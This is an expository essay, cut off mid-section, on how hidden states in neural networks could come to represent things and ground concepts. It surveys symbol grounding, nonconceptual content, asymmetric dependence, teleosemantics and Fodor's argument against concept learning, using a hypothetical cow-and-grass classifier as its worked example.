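# How Internal Representations in Neural Networks Could Ground Concepts

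## Internal states, concepts and the grounding problem

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The input units receive numbers that encode an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every other unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. The layers between the input and output units are called hidden layers. During training, an algorithm compares the output with a target, or looks for regularities among the inputs, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights. Engineers choose the algorithm and the examples, but they do not usually choose what a particular hidden unit will respond to. When training goes well, some pattern of hidden activation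 may occur far more often for photographs of dogs than for photographs of anything else, and researchers will readily call it the network's representation of a dog.

Philosophers have long asked how a physical state in the brain can be about something elsewhere, and the same question applies to a state of a neural network. They distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item, here the pattern of activation. The content is what the item is about, or the condition under which it is correct. Identifying the vehicle can take some care. Nicholas Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* describes a network that Laakso and Cottrell built to classify colours. An instrument took twelve readings of the light reflected by a colour sample. The programmers scaled each reading to a number from 0 to 255 and wrote it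 as eight binary digits, each with its own input unit, for 96 units in all. A single unit with the value 1 stands for nothing by itself, since only the whole group of eight stands for a magnitude.

Content requires more than correlation. Shea says that one state carries correlational information about another when its occurrence changes the other's probability. Such information is everywhere. Smoke carries it about fire, and a network's hidden units carry it about many things even before training, because different inputs produce different activations. But smoke without fire is not an error, whereas a representation can be wrong, so a theory of how network states come to be about things has to explain what makes error possible.

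### The symbol grounding problem

The best-known version of the grounding problem arose from work on symbols rather than neural networks. For several decades, the prevailing theory in cognitive science held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described what such a theory needs: arbitrary physical tokens, explicit rules that combine and recombine the tokens purely by their shape, and a systematic way to interpret the whole as meaning something. The rules never use the interpretation, which is supplied by a person reading a computer's output.

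In 1980, John Searle proposed the Chinese Room thought experiment. Suppose a computer could answer written Chinese so well that nobody could tell its replies from a native speaker's. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the computer's work himself, using its rules to handle the characters by shape and produce the same replies. He would not understand any of them, so he concluded that following the rules is not enough to understand Chinese. Harnad inferred that the meaning of the computer's symbols depends on the people who read them, as the meaning of the words in a book does.

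Harnad illustrates the problem with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only by other Chinese words, so each definition leads to more symbols to look up. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by relying on a first language and on knowing what people tend to write about. Someone learning Chinese as a *first* language would have nothing to rely on and would go from symbol to symbol forever. Harnad adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would not make the task easier, a remark that reads rather differently now that language models learn from text on about that scale.

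Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad agreed but thought this explained almost nothing, because finding the right connection is most of the problem of explaining cognition. His 1990 paper proposed a solution with three layers. The first consists of iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what objects project onto the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. A system can compare icons to judge whether two inputs differ, and by how much, but it cannot use them to identify objects because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. Identification requires the second layer, categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and other things they might be confused with. Each category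 gets a name, and the third layer combines these names into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded, the string "horse & stripes" gives "zebra" a meaning, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from it. Harnad suggested neural networks as a plausible mechanism for learning which features matter in the second layer.

Harnad denies that the two lower layers, the iconic and the categorical, have meaning on their own. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. The categorical layer is an "inert taxonomy". A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has not thereby thought *this is a horse*, because nothing in it yet functions as "this" or "is", and its link to horses is purely causal. For Harnad, meaning requires names to be combined into propositions. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that concepts inherit their content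 from earlier states, since on his account those states have no content.

### What makes a state conceptual

Harnad's demand for recombination is close to a condition that the philosopher Gareth Evans placed on thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that thinking that an object has some property involves two separable abilities, thinking of the object and knowing what it is to have the property. Each ability must be usable in other thoughts, so whoever can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. Evans called this the generality constraint. It works well as a criterion for concepts. By this criterion, a concept is a part of a thought that can also be part of other thoughts.

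Infants' grasp of objects might fail the test. In Renée Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment, babies watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. Their attention returned when the screen seemed to pass through an object hidden behind it, evidently because they expected the object to block the screen. Elizabeth Spelke took this as early use of a concept of an object. But if the ability belongs to a specialised system for tracking objects, and the infant cannot use it in thoughts about anything else, then it violates the generality constraint and the infant represents the world without concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* warns that the conclusion depends on what having a concept requires. If it only requires telling Fs from other things, the infant has concepts, and so does any network that sorts dogs from cats, whereas most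 animals have none if it requires being able to defend the judgement that something is an F.

Not everyone builds Evans's constraint into the definition of a concept. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, defines concepts as the constituents of whatever one can judge or believe. Two concepts differ if a rational person could accept a thought containing the first without accepting the same thought with the second in its place. "Square" and "regular diamond" pick out the same shape but are different concepts, because someone might judge a floor plan to be square and still wonder whether it is a regular diamond. Peacocke holds that a further argument is needed to show that concepts of this kind also obey Evans's constraint.

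### Two definitions of non-conceptual representation

"Non-conceptual" has two meanings in this literature, and authors seldom separate them. In the usual sense, a state is non-conceptual if a creature can be in it without having the concepts needed to state its content. The standard example is colour. People can tell apart two very similar reds side by side without having a separate concept for each, and their experience seems to represent each shade exactly.

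Shea uses the term differently, for a psychological state that has correctness or satisfaction conditions but no constituent structure. For example, a state might be correct just when there is a snake on the ground, although no part of it stands for snakes and no part for the ground. An English sentence is the natural way to report this content, but the sentence has parts that the state lacks.

Tacit knowledge of grammar is non-conceptual by the usual definition but may not be by Shea's. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that ordinary speakers know rules of syntax, which the linguists state in technical terms that most speakers have never met. The state that stores such a rule is therefore non-conceptual by the usual definition. Yet a rule of syntax relates one grammatical category to another, and the state may well have separate parts for the categories, which recur in the states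 for other rules. If so, it has constituent structure and does not meet Shea's definition. If a network has no concepts, all its representations are non-conceptual by the usual definition, so that definition can't distinguish among them. Shea's can, and it is also the one that a researcher could check by looking for reusable parts among the activations.

The usual definition has a second ambiguity. Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that it only concerns what a creature must possess to be in the state, which leaves open whether the state has the same kind of content as beliefs. José Luis Bermúdez answered that a difference in content is the obvious explanation of why beliefs require concepts and perceptions do not, and that the alternatives merely restate that they differ in this way. This matters for grounding because, if both kinds of state share one kind of content, a later concept could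 simply take over what an earlier state was about. Otherwise, a theory of grounding must explain how one kind of content turns into the other.

### From experience to concept

Peacocke argues that early states must have some content if people are to learn concepts from them. Suppose someone learns the concept *pyramid* by being shown pyramids. The learner's experience must give a good reason for applying the concept, since *pyramid* is a concept people apply by looking. But the experience cannot already contain the concept, because then the lesson would be unnecessary. So it must be possible to see an object as pyramid-shaped without having the concept of a pyramid.

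John McDowell, the leading opponent of nonconceptual content, holds that experience can give a reason for a belief only if the experience is itself conceptual, because a thinker must be able to examine how the experience bears on the belief. He suggests that people have concepts even for fine shades of colour, of the form "that shade". Critics reply that a concept must be usable again after the sample is gone, and that people can distinguish far more shades than they can remember. Peacocke adds that a colour seen for the first time already looks a specific way, before the viewer could recognise it. He replies to McDowell's point about reasons that a thinker can ask "Is its looking that way a reason to judge that it's square?" and so use a concept to refer to a way of looking that is not itself conceptual. This seems right as far as it goes, because a thing need not be conceptual for someone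 to think about it.

The constraint on order carries over to networks, so a state from which a system learns a concept cannot have that concept as a component. Not all of Peacocke's account carries over, because he is writing about conscious experience and what it is rational to judge on the basis of it. He says explicitly that the ways things look belong to the conscious person and not merely to some mechanism inside.

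Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, had already connected the philosophical idea to neural networks. He criticized classical cognitive science as "conceptualist" because it models the mind as relations among concepts, with sensors and muscles attached to the concepts at the edges. It assumes concepts from the start and does not explain how they came to be. Cussins thought this kind of explanation was wrong for connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, and proposed to explain cognitive properties as constructions out of non-cognitive ones. The construction starts from content that consists in abilities. At this level, a creature perceives its environment in terms of what it can do there, such as reach one thing or get around another. Cussins calls these states proto-thoughts. They succeed or fail in guiding action, while truth and falsity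 apply only to full thoughts. A species or an individual has to achieve even the distinction between a mind and a world independent of it.

This account is attractive for a theory of networks because it gives learning a starting point that is neither a concept nor a mere correlation. But it fits a network that steers a robot, and so has abilities to act in an environment, better than one that only labels photographs. A photograph labeler has hardly any such abilities, so its states would need another source of content. It is also unclear whether success and failure are enough. Bermúdez argued for non-conceptual states that can be true or false, because he wanted to explain what animals and infants do by what they take to be the case.

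### Whether a creature without concepts can represent anything

Philosophers who accept non-conceptual content agree that a creature with concepts can have it, but they disagree about whether a creature with no concepts can too. Peacocke named the claim that it can the autonomy thesis, and argued against it in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a state has genuine spatial content only if the creature grasps its surroundings as at least minimally objective. To do that, it must use its perceptions to build up and revise a single layout of the environment, in which it can recognise a place as one where it has been before. This requires keeping track of its own changing position in the layout, which Peacocke thought it could not do without a rudimentary concept of itself, a primitive *I*. He concluded that philosophers have to explain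 conceptual and non-conceptual content together, with neither as the foundation of the other.

Bermúdez objected to the last step. He argued that representing one's position relative to other things may require some way of registering where one is, but does not obviously require a concept, meaning a component of thought that can be combined with any other. He proposed that a non-conceptual point of view could play the same role. Peacocke was unconvinced in 1994, but by 2001 he was defending the claim that some of the content of human experience can be identical to that of creatures with no concepts, or only very simple ones. In a 2002 postscript he fully accepted autonomy, reasoning that the spatial abilities in his argument need no concept of the first person.

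So the main argument against autonomy no longer has its author's support, but the positive case for autonomy is less secure than that suggests. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (1998), derive autonomy from two premises. The first is that having a concept means appreciating reasons for applying it, which only creatures with language can do. The second is that the behaviour of some creatures without language has to be explained by what they represent and want. Those creatures must therefore represent things without concepts. Anyone who thinks there can be concepts without language can reject the first premise. The second is weak when applied to networks, because weights and activations already explain any output completely. Neurons may explain animal behaviour just as completely, and few people conclude that animals represent nothing.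 But a defender of content in networks still has to show that it explains something the arithmetic doesn't.

Evans held an intermediate view. He allowed that animals could have informational states with content. On his account, a sound acquires spatial content for an organism when the input that encodes its direction is linked to behaviour in an advantageous way, as in a rat that swims towards the source of a noise. He denied that such states amount to conscious experience unless they provide input to a system that reasons with concepts. His example was blindsight, in which patients who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field still guess well above chance about what is there. Bermúdez and Macpherson find this combination unstable and reject the restriction on experience. Evans's concession that informational states can have content is enough for the question of what a network's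 states are about, because it does not depend on whether the network is conscious.

A network's concepts can draw on earlier states that are already about things only if autonomy is true. At the start of training, the network's weights are random or arbitrary and it has no concepts. If autonomy is false, none of its states can be about anything until it has at least one concept. Concepts would then have to be present in the initial design or appear together with all other content. Jerry Fodor ended up roughly at the first option through a different argument, about learning. The second is coherent, and Peacocke's early view comes close to suggesting it, but the earlier states would then merely cause the concepts without supplying their content. Autonomy removes this obstacle, but it does not explain what makes one hidden state about dogs and another about nothing.

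### Five senses of grounding

When people ask for grounding, they usually mean that missing explanation, but Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023 and published in 2026. They revive Harnad's question for language models, which compute with long lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
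|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and internal patterns for kicking a ball |
| Relational | A linguistic representation and others like it | "Bachelor", "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | The ways in which two speakers use an expression | Checking in conversation that both mean the same dog |
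| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | The medical program MYCIN and its rules about blood infections |

Only the referential sense of grounding connects a system to the world outside it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for its priority by ruling out the alternatives. Linking a word to a stored image doesn't explain what makes the image about anything. Linking it to a database entry leaves the same question open, and so does conversation, since speakers can agree on a meaning only if their own internal states already have meaning. Relations among words are also insufficient, because indefinitely many webs of words could be equally coherent, and something other than coherence has to pick out the one that fits the actual world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that only the referential sense is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved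 for language models.

By this standard Harnad's solution also fails, because it grounds symbols in iconic and categorical representations, which themselves need grounding. This criticism is a little hasty, since Harnad said that icons were connected to horses causally and never claimed that they were about horses because of some further representation. But the objection is still correct in one respect, because he did not explain how a causal connection that means nothing on its own can give a name its meaning.

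In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad agreed that grounding concerns the connection between words and their referents, but disagreed about what supplies it. Most words can be grounded indirectly, through definitions, and in his work on dictionaries a set of about 1,000 grounded words was enough to define all the rest. But a speaker has to ground that first set directly, through the capacity to recognise and handle the things themselves. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the connection comes instead from the information a state carries about the world, together with a history of selection that kept the state because it carried that information. Their account also leaves open which things a network's states are about. Because a network's training is so unlike a human life, the pattern researchers label "dog" may track a feature that is useful for prediction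 but matches no human concept.

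## How an internal state comes to stand for something outside the system

Most theories of what makes one hidden state about dogs and another about nothing begin with correlation and then add a further condition. If P(G) is the probability of a condition G, and P(G | F) its probability given a state F, then F carries correlational information about G when:

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

This relation is symmetrical, because P(G | F) / P(G) always equals P(F | G) / P(F). If smoke carries information about fire, fire also carries information about smoke. Representation isn't symmetrical, since a painting can represent a cow without the cow representing the painting.

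A hypothetical example illustrates the other difficulties. Engineers train an image classifier to label photographs "cow" or "no cow". In their 10,000 training photographs, cows nearly always stand on grass, and grass rarely appears without a cow. After training, a hidden state H is active for 1,000 of the photographs, and the network outputs "cow" exactly when H is active.

| Photograph contains | Number of photographs | H active |
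|---|---|---|
| Cow and grass | 980 | 950 |
| Cow, no grass | 20 | 4 |
| Grass, no cow | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 8,980 | 28 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A tenth of the photographs contain a cow, so P(cow) = 0.10. Of the 1,000 photographs that activate H, 954 contain a cow, so P(cow | H) = 0.954. The figures for grass are almost the same, with P(grass) = 0.10 and P(grass | H) = 0.968. H carries a great deal of information about both cows and grass. The network labels 99.1% of the photographs correctly.

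The engineers then take 100 photographs of cows on beaches and 100 of empty meadows. H is active for 20 of the cows and 90 of the meadows, so P(cow | H) is 20/110, or about 0.18, and P(grass | H) is about 0.82. An active H is now evidence that there is *no* cow. By the definition, it still carries information about cows, since 0.18 differs from 0.5, the fraction of the new photographs that contain a cow. But the network labels only 30 of the 200 photographs correctly.

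The correlations don't determine whether H represents grass or represents cows badly, as someone who mistakes a coat for an intruder in the dark represents an intruder wrongly. Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't help, because "cow or grass" has a probability of 0.972 when H is active, higher than either "cow" or "grass" alone. If the 28 remaining photographs show green carpets and billiard tables, then "cow or grass or green carpet or billiard table" has a probability of 1 whenever H is active, and with that content H was never wrongly active in training. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. There is also a problem of distance, because H correlates with a fine green texture in the image, with the light that reached the camera, with the grass that reflected the light, and with a farmer who owns the field.

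### What researchers in different fields count as a representation

Many researchers use the word "representation" without settling any of this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing usage into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used.

At the level of information, any state that carries information about something represents it, so H represents cows, grass and billiard tables all at once. Machine learning researchers commonly use the word this way, calling the activity of any hidden layer a representation of the input. Baker and colleagues don't consider this usage a mistake, because it lets computer scientists compare the mathematical properties of representations without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it can't account for misrepresentation. Someone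 who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual states carry as much information about its position as before.

At the usable level, researchers require a state to carry information that is relevant to the system's goals or in a format another part of the system could read, and often both. The usual test is a linear probe. Neuroscientists say that the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, represents kinds of objects partly because a linear probe can read them from its activity. A state at this level can be wrong, but only relative to a task the researcher assumes. Suppose the brain's fusiform face area responds to an electrical outlet just as it does to a face. The response is a mistake if the area's task is to find people, but without an assumed task it is a correct response to "face or outlet". H shows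 how much depends on the assumed task, because on the training photographs a probe that used H to detect cows would be right 99.1% of the time, and one that used H to detect grass would be right 99.4% of the time.

At the level of actual use, the state must affect what the system does. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition. Many philosophers work at this level, and some add that a history of selection must have established the state's role. Switching off H would stop the network from ever answering "cow", so the network certainly uses H, but this doesn't show whether it uses H as a sign of cows or of grass. Researchers have disagreed for decades about the same question in frogs. A region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers prey capture, but it is still disputed whether the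 region's content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object".

In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers placed their own thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody did the reverse. So a computer scientist who writes that a network represents cows and a philosopher who denies it may mean different things by "represents" rather than disagree about the network. Grounding requires at least that a representation can be wrong, and philosophers try to explain in their theories how this is possible without relying on a task that a researcher has assumed.

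### Asymmetric dependence

According to Jerry Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, published in 1990, what a thought is about depends on which of its correlations would survive without the others. Suppose that cows cause someone to think *cow*, and that a horse in fog occasionally does too. If cows did not cause the thought, horses in fog would not either, but cows would still cause it if horses in fog did not. The link with horses depends on the link with cows, but not the reverse, so the thought is about cows and applying it to a horse is an error.

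The test favours grass when applied to H as it now works. H responds to only 20% of cows shown without grass but still responds to 90% of meadows without cows, so its link with cows depends on its link with grass. When applied to H's history, however, the test favours cows. If H had not correlated with cows during training, the algorithm would not have connected it to the output "cow" and would probably never have tuned it to grass.

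Shea uses both kinds of reasoning in the same paper. He argues from history about NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, claiming that a hidden state came to correlate with certain letter shapes only because its correlation with vowels was useful in training. He argues from present abilities about newborn babies, who prefer to look at blobs arranged roughly like a face. Their ability to detect faces seems to depend on their ability to detect blobs, so on Fodor's theory they do not yet represent faces. Shea remarks in a footnote that it is unclear how to assess the relevant counterfactuals, and the conclusion about H depends on that assessment.

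The version based on present responses also fails to single out grass as what H represents. H responds to grass only because grass produces a green texture in the image, and it responds to the same texture on a billiard table. Its content would then be only a pattern of pixels. Fodor wrote in 1994 that he assumed content reduced to information somehow, "but, please, don't ask me how".

That H detects cows by means of grass doesn't settle what H represents. Philosophers call the mechanism that keeps a representation connected to what it represents its sustaining mechanism, and these mechanisms routinely involve things other than what is represented. For example, people recognise cows by their outline and their mooing, but the concept *cow* is still about cows.

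### Content from a history of selection

Teleosemantic theories rely on what actually happened rather than what would have happened, and they start from the biological notion of a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying information about something, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

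Shea developed a version called infotel semantics in 2007. On this view, a state correlates with many things, and its content is the one whose correlation with it explains why evolution or training shaped the system to behave as it does. Training made the network output "cow" whenever H is active. The algorithm strengthened that connection because the correct label was usually "cow" when H was active, and the label was correct because the photograph contained a cow. Grass was useful only because it accompanied cows. So H represents cows, and its responses to the 90 empty meadows are errors. An engineer would likewise describe H as a cow detector that has learned a bad shortcut.

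Not all teleosemanticists would accept that answer. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes two camps that Karen Neander called "high church" and "low church". High-church theories tie content to whatever explains successful behaviour, while low-church theories, including Neander's own, tie it to what the creature can discriminate. In her view, a frog that snaps at a small dark object other than a fly has made no error, because its detection mechanism has worked properly. By the same reasoning, H represents grass, or perhaps only green texture, since nothing in the network has broken down when H responds to a meadow. Shea replies that some functions extend into the environment, so conditions there can keep them from being fulfilled even when every internal part is working.

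Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimus make the low-church view seem natural. Kimus like the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk, which keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. No living kimu has ever met a snorf. Most people would say that a kimu's internal state is about redness, but Shea is willing to say that it represents the snorf-free direction. He thinks the contrary intuition comes from imagining that kimus consciously see red. He may be right, but the case also shows that, on high-church theories, a state can be about something that has no effect on it, provided its correlation with that thing explains why the behaviour persisted.

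### Task functions and structural correspondence

Shea's 2018 theory extends infotel semantics to systems with many interacting parts. It starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that have been stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback or their contribution to the organism's persistence. The content of a state is the correlation that plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. A correlation's role is mediated if the explanation depends on a further correlation.

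Shea illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a line to a power source. One component, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, with the position of the power source. A third computes the difference, δ = t − r, and a fourth turns δ into a velocity. Suppose the light along the line fades steadily from one end to the other. Then r also correlates with brightness, but brightness helps explain how the robot reaches the power source only given that brightness varies with position. So r represents position. The theory doesn't give a unique answer for t, which might represent the position of a power source or of something worth reaching. Shea accepts that no fact about the robot determines which.

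On this theory, H represents cows, because grass plays its role through the fact that cows stand on it. It is less clear whether finding cows is a task function at all, because the network recognises cows in many poses but on only one kind of background, and it is hard to say how much variation robustness requires.

The answer is also less certain if other hidden states help to detect cows. Suppose a second state responds to cow-like shapes, and a third combines it with H to produce the output. One could still interpret all three as cow detectors, two of them unreliable. Shea considers a similar network in which one state correlates with shape, another with colour and a third with the category of the object. He argues that giving all three the same content would explain less about how the network performs its task. That is a reason to say that H represents grass rather than cows. But grass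 does not help to identify an object in the way that shape and colour do, because it indicates a cow only where cows happen to stand on it. The word "unmediated" was meant to exclude that sort of dependence. Two parts of the theory therefore support different answers. Either way, the content of H can depend on the other states in the network, even if H's own correlations stay the same.

The theory allows a second basis for content, structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among the things they represent. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell is active at a particular location. The pattern in which these cells activate one another corresponds to the distances between locations, and rats appear to use it to plan routes. Like a correlation, the correspondence has to explain how the animal performs a task. The invented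 classifier might contain such a structure if its engineers also trained it on other animals. Its activation pattern for cows might lie closer to the pattern for horses than to the one for camels. This would match the animals' habitats better than their ancestry, since camels are the closer relatives of cows. But if nothing in the network uses the distances between patterns, the match contributes nothing to content. Even a structure that the system uses can leave the content open. For example, the rat's map fits both absolute and relative distances between locations.

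Shea doesn't think that a good theory should remove all such indeterminacy. A frog's visual system is too simple to distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects, so a theory that assigned it just one of these contents would claim too much. Indeterminacy can also belong to a whole system. One area of the prefrontal cortex helps monkeys judge the main colour of a display of dots. One of its states might represent either that most of the dots are red or that red predominates in overall colour density. Another might represent either that the reward depends on the majority of dots or that it depends on the density. The system makes sense if both states are about the number of dots, or if both are about density, but not if one is about each. For grounding concepts, it would do little harm if H were indeterminate between cows and cattle, but indeterminacy between cows and grass would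 be much more serious.

All of this assumes that there are objective facts about what explains what. Shea makes the assumption openly and points out that other sciences make it too. According to his replies to reviewers, Frances Egan argues that his account contains a pragmatic element he has not recognised. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a paper named after the book it discusses, objects instead that cognitive science explains patterns of behaviour whether or not anyone counts them as successes. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture, and it is hard to say what would make this a success or a failure. Without the emphasis on success, the case that the network's internal state represents cows weakens, because the network's answers to the empty meadows need explaining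 as much as its correct answers do, and the correlation with grass explains both.

### The two conditions for referential grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from these theories, without choosing among them, that they think most philosophers in the area would accept. First, the state must stand in a causal-informational relation to something in the world, possibly through a long and indirect chain. Second, it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information, which the system then uses. Their example is a neuron in the visual cortex that evolution selected for detecting edges. In the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three notched discs seem to form the corners of a white triangle, such neurons misrepresent because they fail to perform their function, responding to edges that aren't there.

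H meets the first condition for both cows and grass. The second depends on what training selected H to carry information about, and "cows" and "grass" are both reasonable answers, because H carried information about cows by carrying information about grass. So the two conditions can establish that H represents something without establishing what it represents. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about determinate content because they think theories of content should be scientific and explanatory. That is a fair reply to someone who demands a single exact content for every state, but it is less convincing here, because explaining how the concept *cow* gets its content requires knowing whether the earlier states were about cows.

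They also doubt that the training objective of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, selects for states that track the world beyond what matching requires. A photograph labelled "cow" is an image with a one-word caption, so the same doubt seems to apply to H. If it does, H fails the second condition and represents neither cows nor grass. H could be defended on the grounds that a label is correct only if there is a cow in the photograph, but people supplied the labels, so that standard may come from them.

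### Whether people supply the content

Suppose that two engineers train identical networks on the same 10,000 photographs. One labels them by whether they contain a cow and the other by whether they contain grass, and the two networks happen to end up with the same weights. According to infotel semantics, H represents cows in one network and grass in the other, so the content seems to have been in the engineers' heads. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, made a similar point about PID controllers, which keep things like temperature steady. People also tune those for success and judge the result. Cojocariu applies the objection to language models. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas a language model depends on the people who rate its answers for its connection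 to the world.

Defenders of teleosemantics can accept that the two networks differ in content, because they already hold that a network's history affects what it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a network whose random initial weights happened to equal those of a trained language model would represent nothing, although even brief further training would begin to change that. These defenders can also deny that the engineers' intentions determine the content. The training algorithm responds to the labels and has no access to what anyone meant by them. If the labellers had marked every bison as a cow, training would have rewarded H for responding to bison, whatever the engineer intended.

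The labels also determine much less of what a network represents than the objection suggests. Shea agrees that NETtalk's output units represent speech sounds because the modellers calculated errors against speech sounds. But no one specified that the hidden layer should distinguish vowels from consonants. It learned to do so because the distinction helped reduce those errors, and that usefulness gave the hidden states their content.

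Coelho Mollo and Millière add that depending on other people is normal. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through others, yet they can still think about it. This shows that reference can pass along a chain of speakers, but not that a system with no content of its own can join the chain, since everyone who learns the word "uranium" can already think about many other things.

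A classifier that learns from human labels is therefore a poor test of whether content can arise where there was none before. Shea gives little attention to functions that people assign, as Rupert notes, because an intention to assign a function already has content. A better test would be a network that controls a barn gate and learns from a scale behind it, which registers whether something as heavy as a cow has come through. An engineer would still have chosen the scale, but the standard of success doesn't have to come from something that can think. Natural selection can't think, yet it fixed what counts as success when a frog snaps at a fly. The objection is strongest when every correction depends on human judgement, and it weakens as more of the feedback comes from the world.

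### Contents that match no human concept

The candidates so far are all easy to name in English, but the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly "alien", as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it. H might track a fine green texture in the lower part of a picture, which meadows, carpets and billiard tables can all produce and for which there is no word. A researcher who labelled H "cow" or "grass" would then be mistranslating it.

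On Shea's account, H could have content even if nobody can state it, because a simple state may have a definite condition of success that natural language can express only approximately. Such a condition still has to explain something, so it should predict when the state will be active and what will happen if researchers change it. The green texture passes the first test, since it accounts for the billiard tables.

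On Shea's theory, an arbitrary collection of conditions also can't be a content. The correlation has to hold for a single reason, and the condition has to be of a kind that can figure in causal explanations. Grass and billiard tables both activate H because of their green texture, but H correlates with cows and billiard tables for different reasons, so "cow or billiard table" can't be its content.

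The contents are likely to be more alien on some theories than on others. If content depends on what a state can discriminate, as Neander holds, strange contents should be common, because networks often respond to features that people ignore. If content depends on what explains success, a network that succeeds by matching human labels will tend to have familiar contents near its output, where states most directly determine the label. Earlier states could still track features that no human would pick out, as could states in a network that learned without labels. If H turned out to be about a green texture, the concept *cow* could not simply get its content from H, although H might still help to cause the concept.

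## How training produces representations that were not there before

A theory of content may explain why a hidden state in a trained network is about cows, or about grass, without explaining how a network that started with random weights came to have that state. Learning is the natural explanation, but Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that concepts can't be learned. He was writing about people, and concluded that nobody learns the concepts *carburettor* or *hippie*, but his argument should apply to any system that learns.

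### Fodor's argument from hypothesis testing

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, separate three versions of the argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The 1981 version, which influenced cognitive science most, runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning a concept is a rational process, in which experience gives the learner evidence about what the concept applies to.
2. The only process of this kind is forming hypotheses and testing them.
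3. To test a hypothesis, a learner must first represent it, using concepts the learner already has.
4. So learning can produce new combinations of existing concepts, but no concept that exceeds what the existing ones can express.
5. Most concepts that correspond to single words are not combinations of simpler concepts.
6. So people do not learn most of these concepts, which must be innate.

A standard laboratory task shows why steps 3 and 4 are plausible. Participants look at shapes that vary in size and colour and try to work out which ones the experimenter calls a "dax". If a dax is anything small or red, only someone who already has *small*, *red* and *or* can propose the correct rule. Statistical models of the task have the same limitation. In a Bayesian model, the probability of a hypothesis h after some data d is:

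P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

The data can change the probability of any hypothesis on the initial list, but they can't add a new one. Fodor concluded that these experiments study how people form beliefs about concepts they already have.

He insisted on the first premise because not every way of gaining a concept is learning. Someone might see a swan and, through some quirk of the brain, acquire the concept *Saturn*, even though the swan isn't evidence of anything about Saturn. Premise 5 is an empirical claim. Fodor and his colleagues examined many attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms and thought nearly all had failed. Prototypes, which describe typical members of a category, did no better, because the prototypes of *brown* and *cow* don't combine into the prototype of *brown cow*.

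Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated every future culture and technology. That is a good reason to think the conclusion is false, but it doesn't show which premise is wrong. Even Fodor wrote in 1981 that he was "not convinced".

### The dilemma for connectionism

Neural networks look like an obvious counterexample, because nobody programs a dog detector into them. Fodor replied that they offer nothing new. Connectionists say that representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern across many units, rather than a single unit, stands for each thing. Fodor asked what the representations were distributed over, and said there were two possible answers.

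The first answer is neurons. In that case, he said, connectionism only describes how a brain implements its representations. Every psychological theory needs some implementation, and no one believes that each representation has its own neuron.

The alternative is that some representations are distributed over others. Fodor read the philosopher Paul Churchland this way, taking each hidden unit to stand for a small, complicated feature and the whole pattern for a weighted combination of those features. But then a new representation is just a compound of old ones, and according to premise 5, most concepts are not compounds.

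### How old representations can support a new one

Eric Margolis replied to the argument about concepts in 1998 and later developed the reply with Stephen Laurence. In *Learning Matters* (2011), they explain it with the concept *zebra*. Harnad had built this concept from "horse" and "stripes", but on Margolis and Laurence's account it isn't a description.

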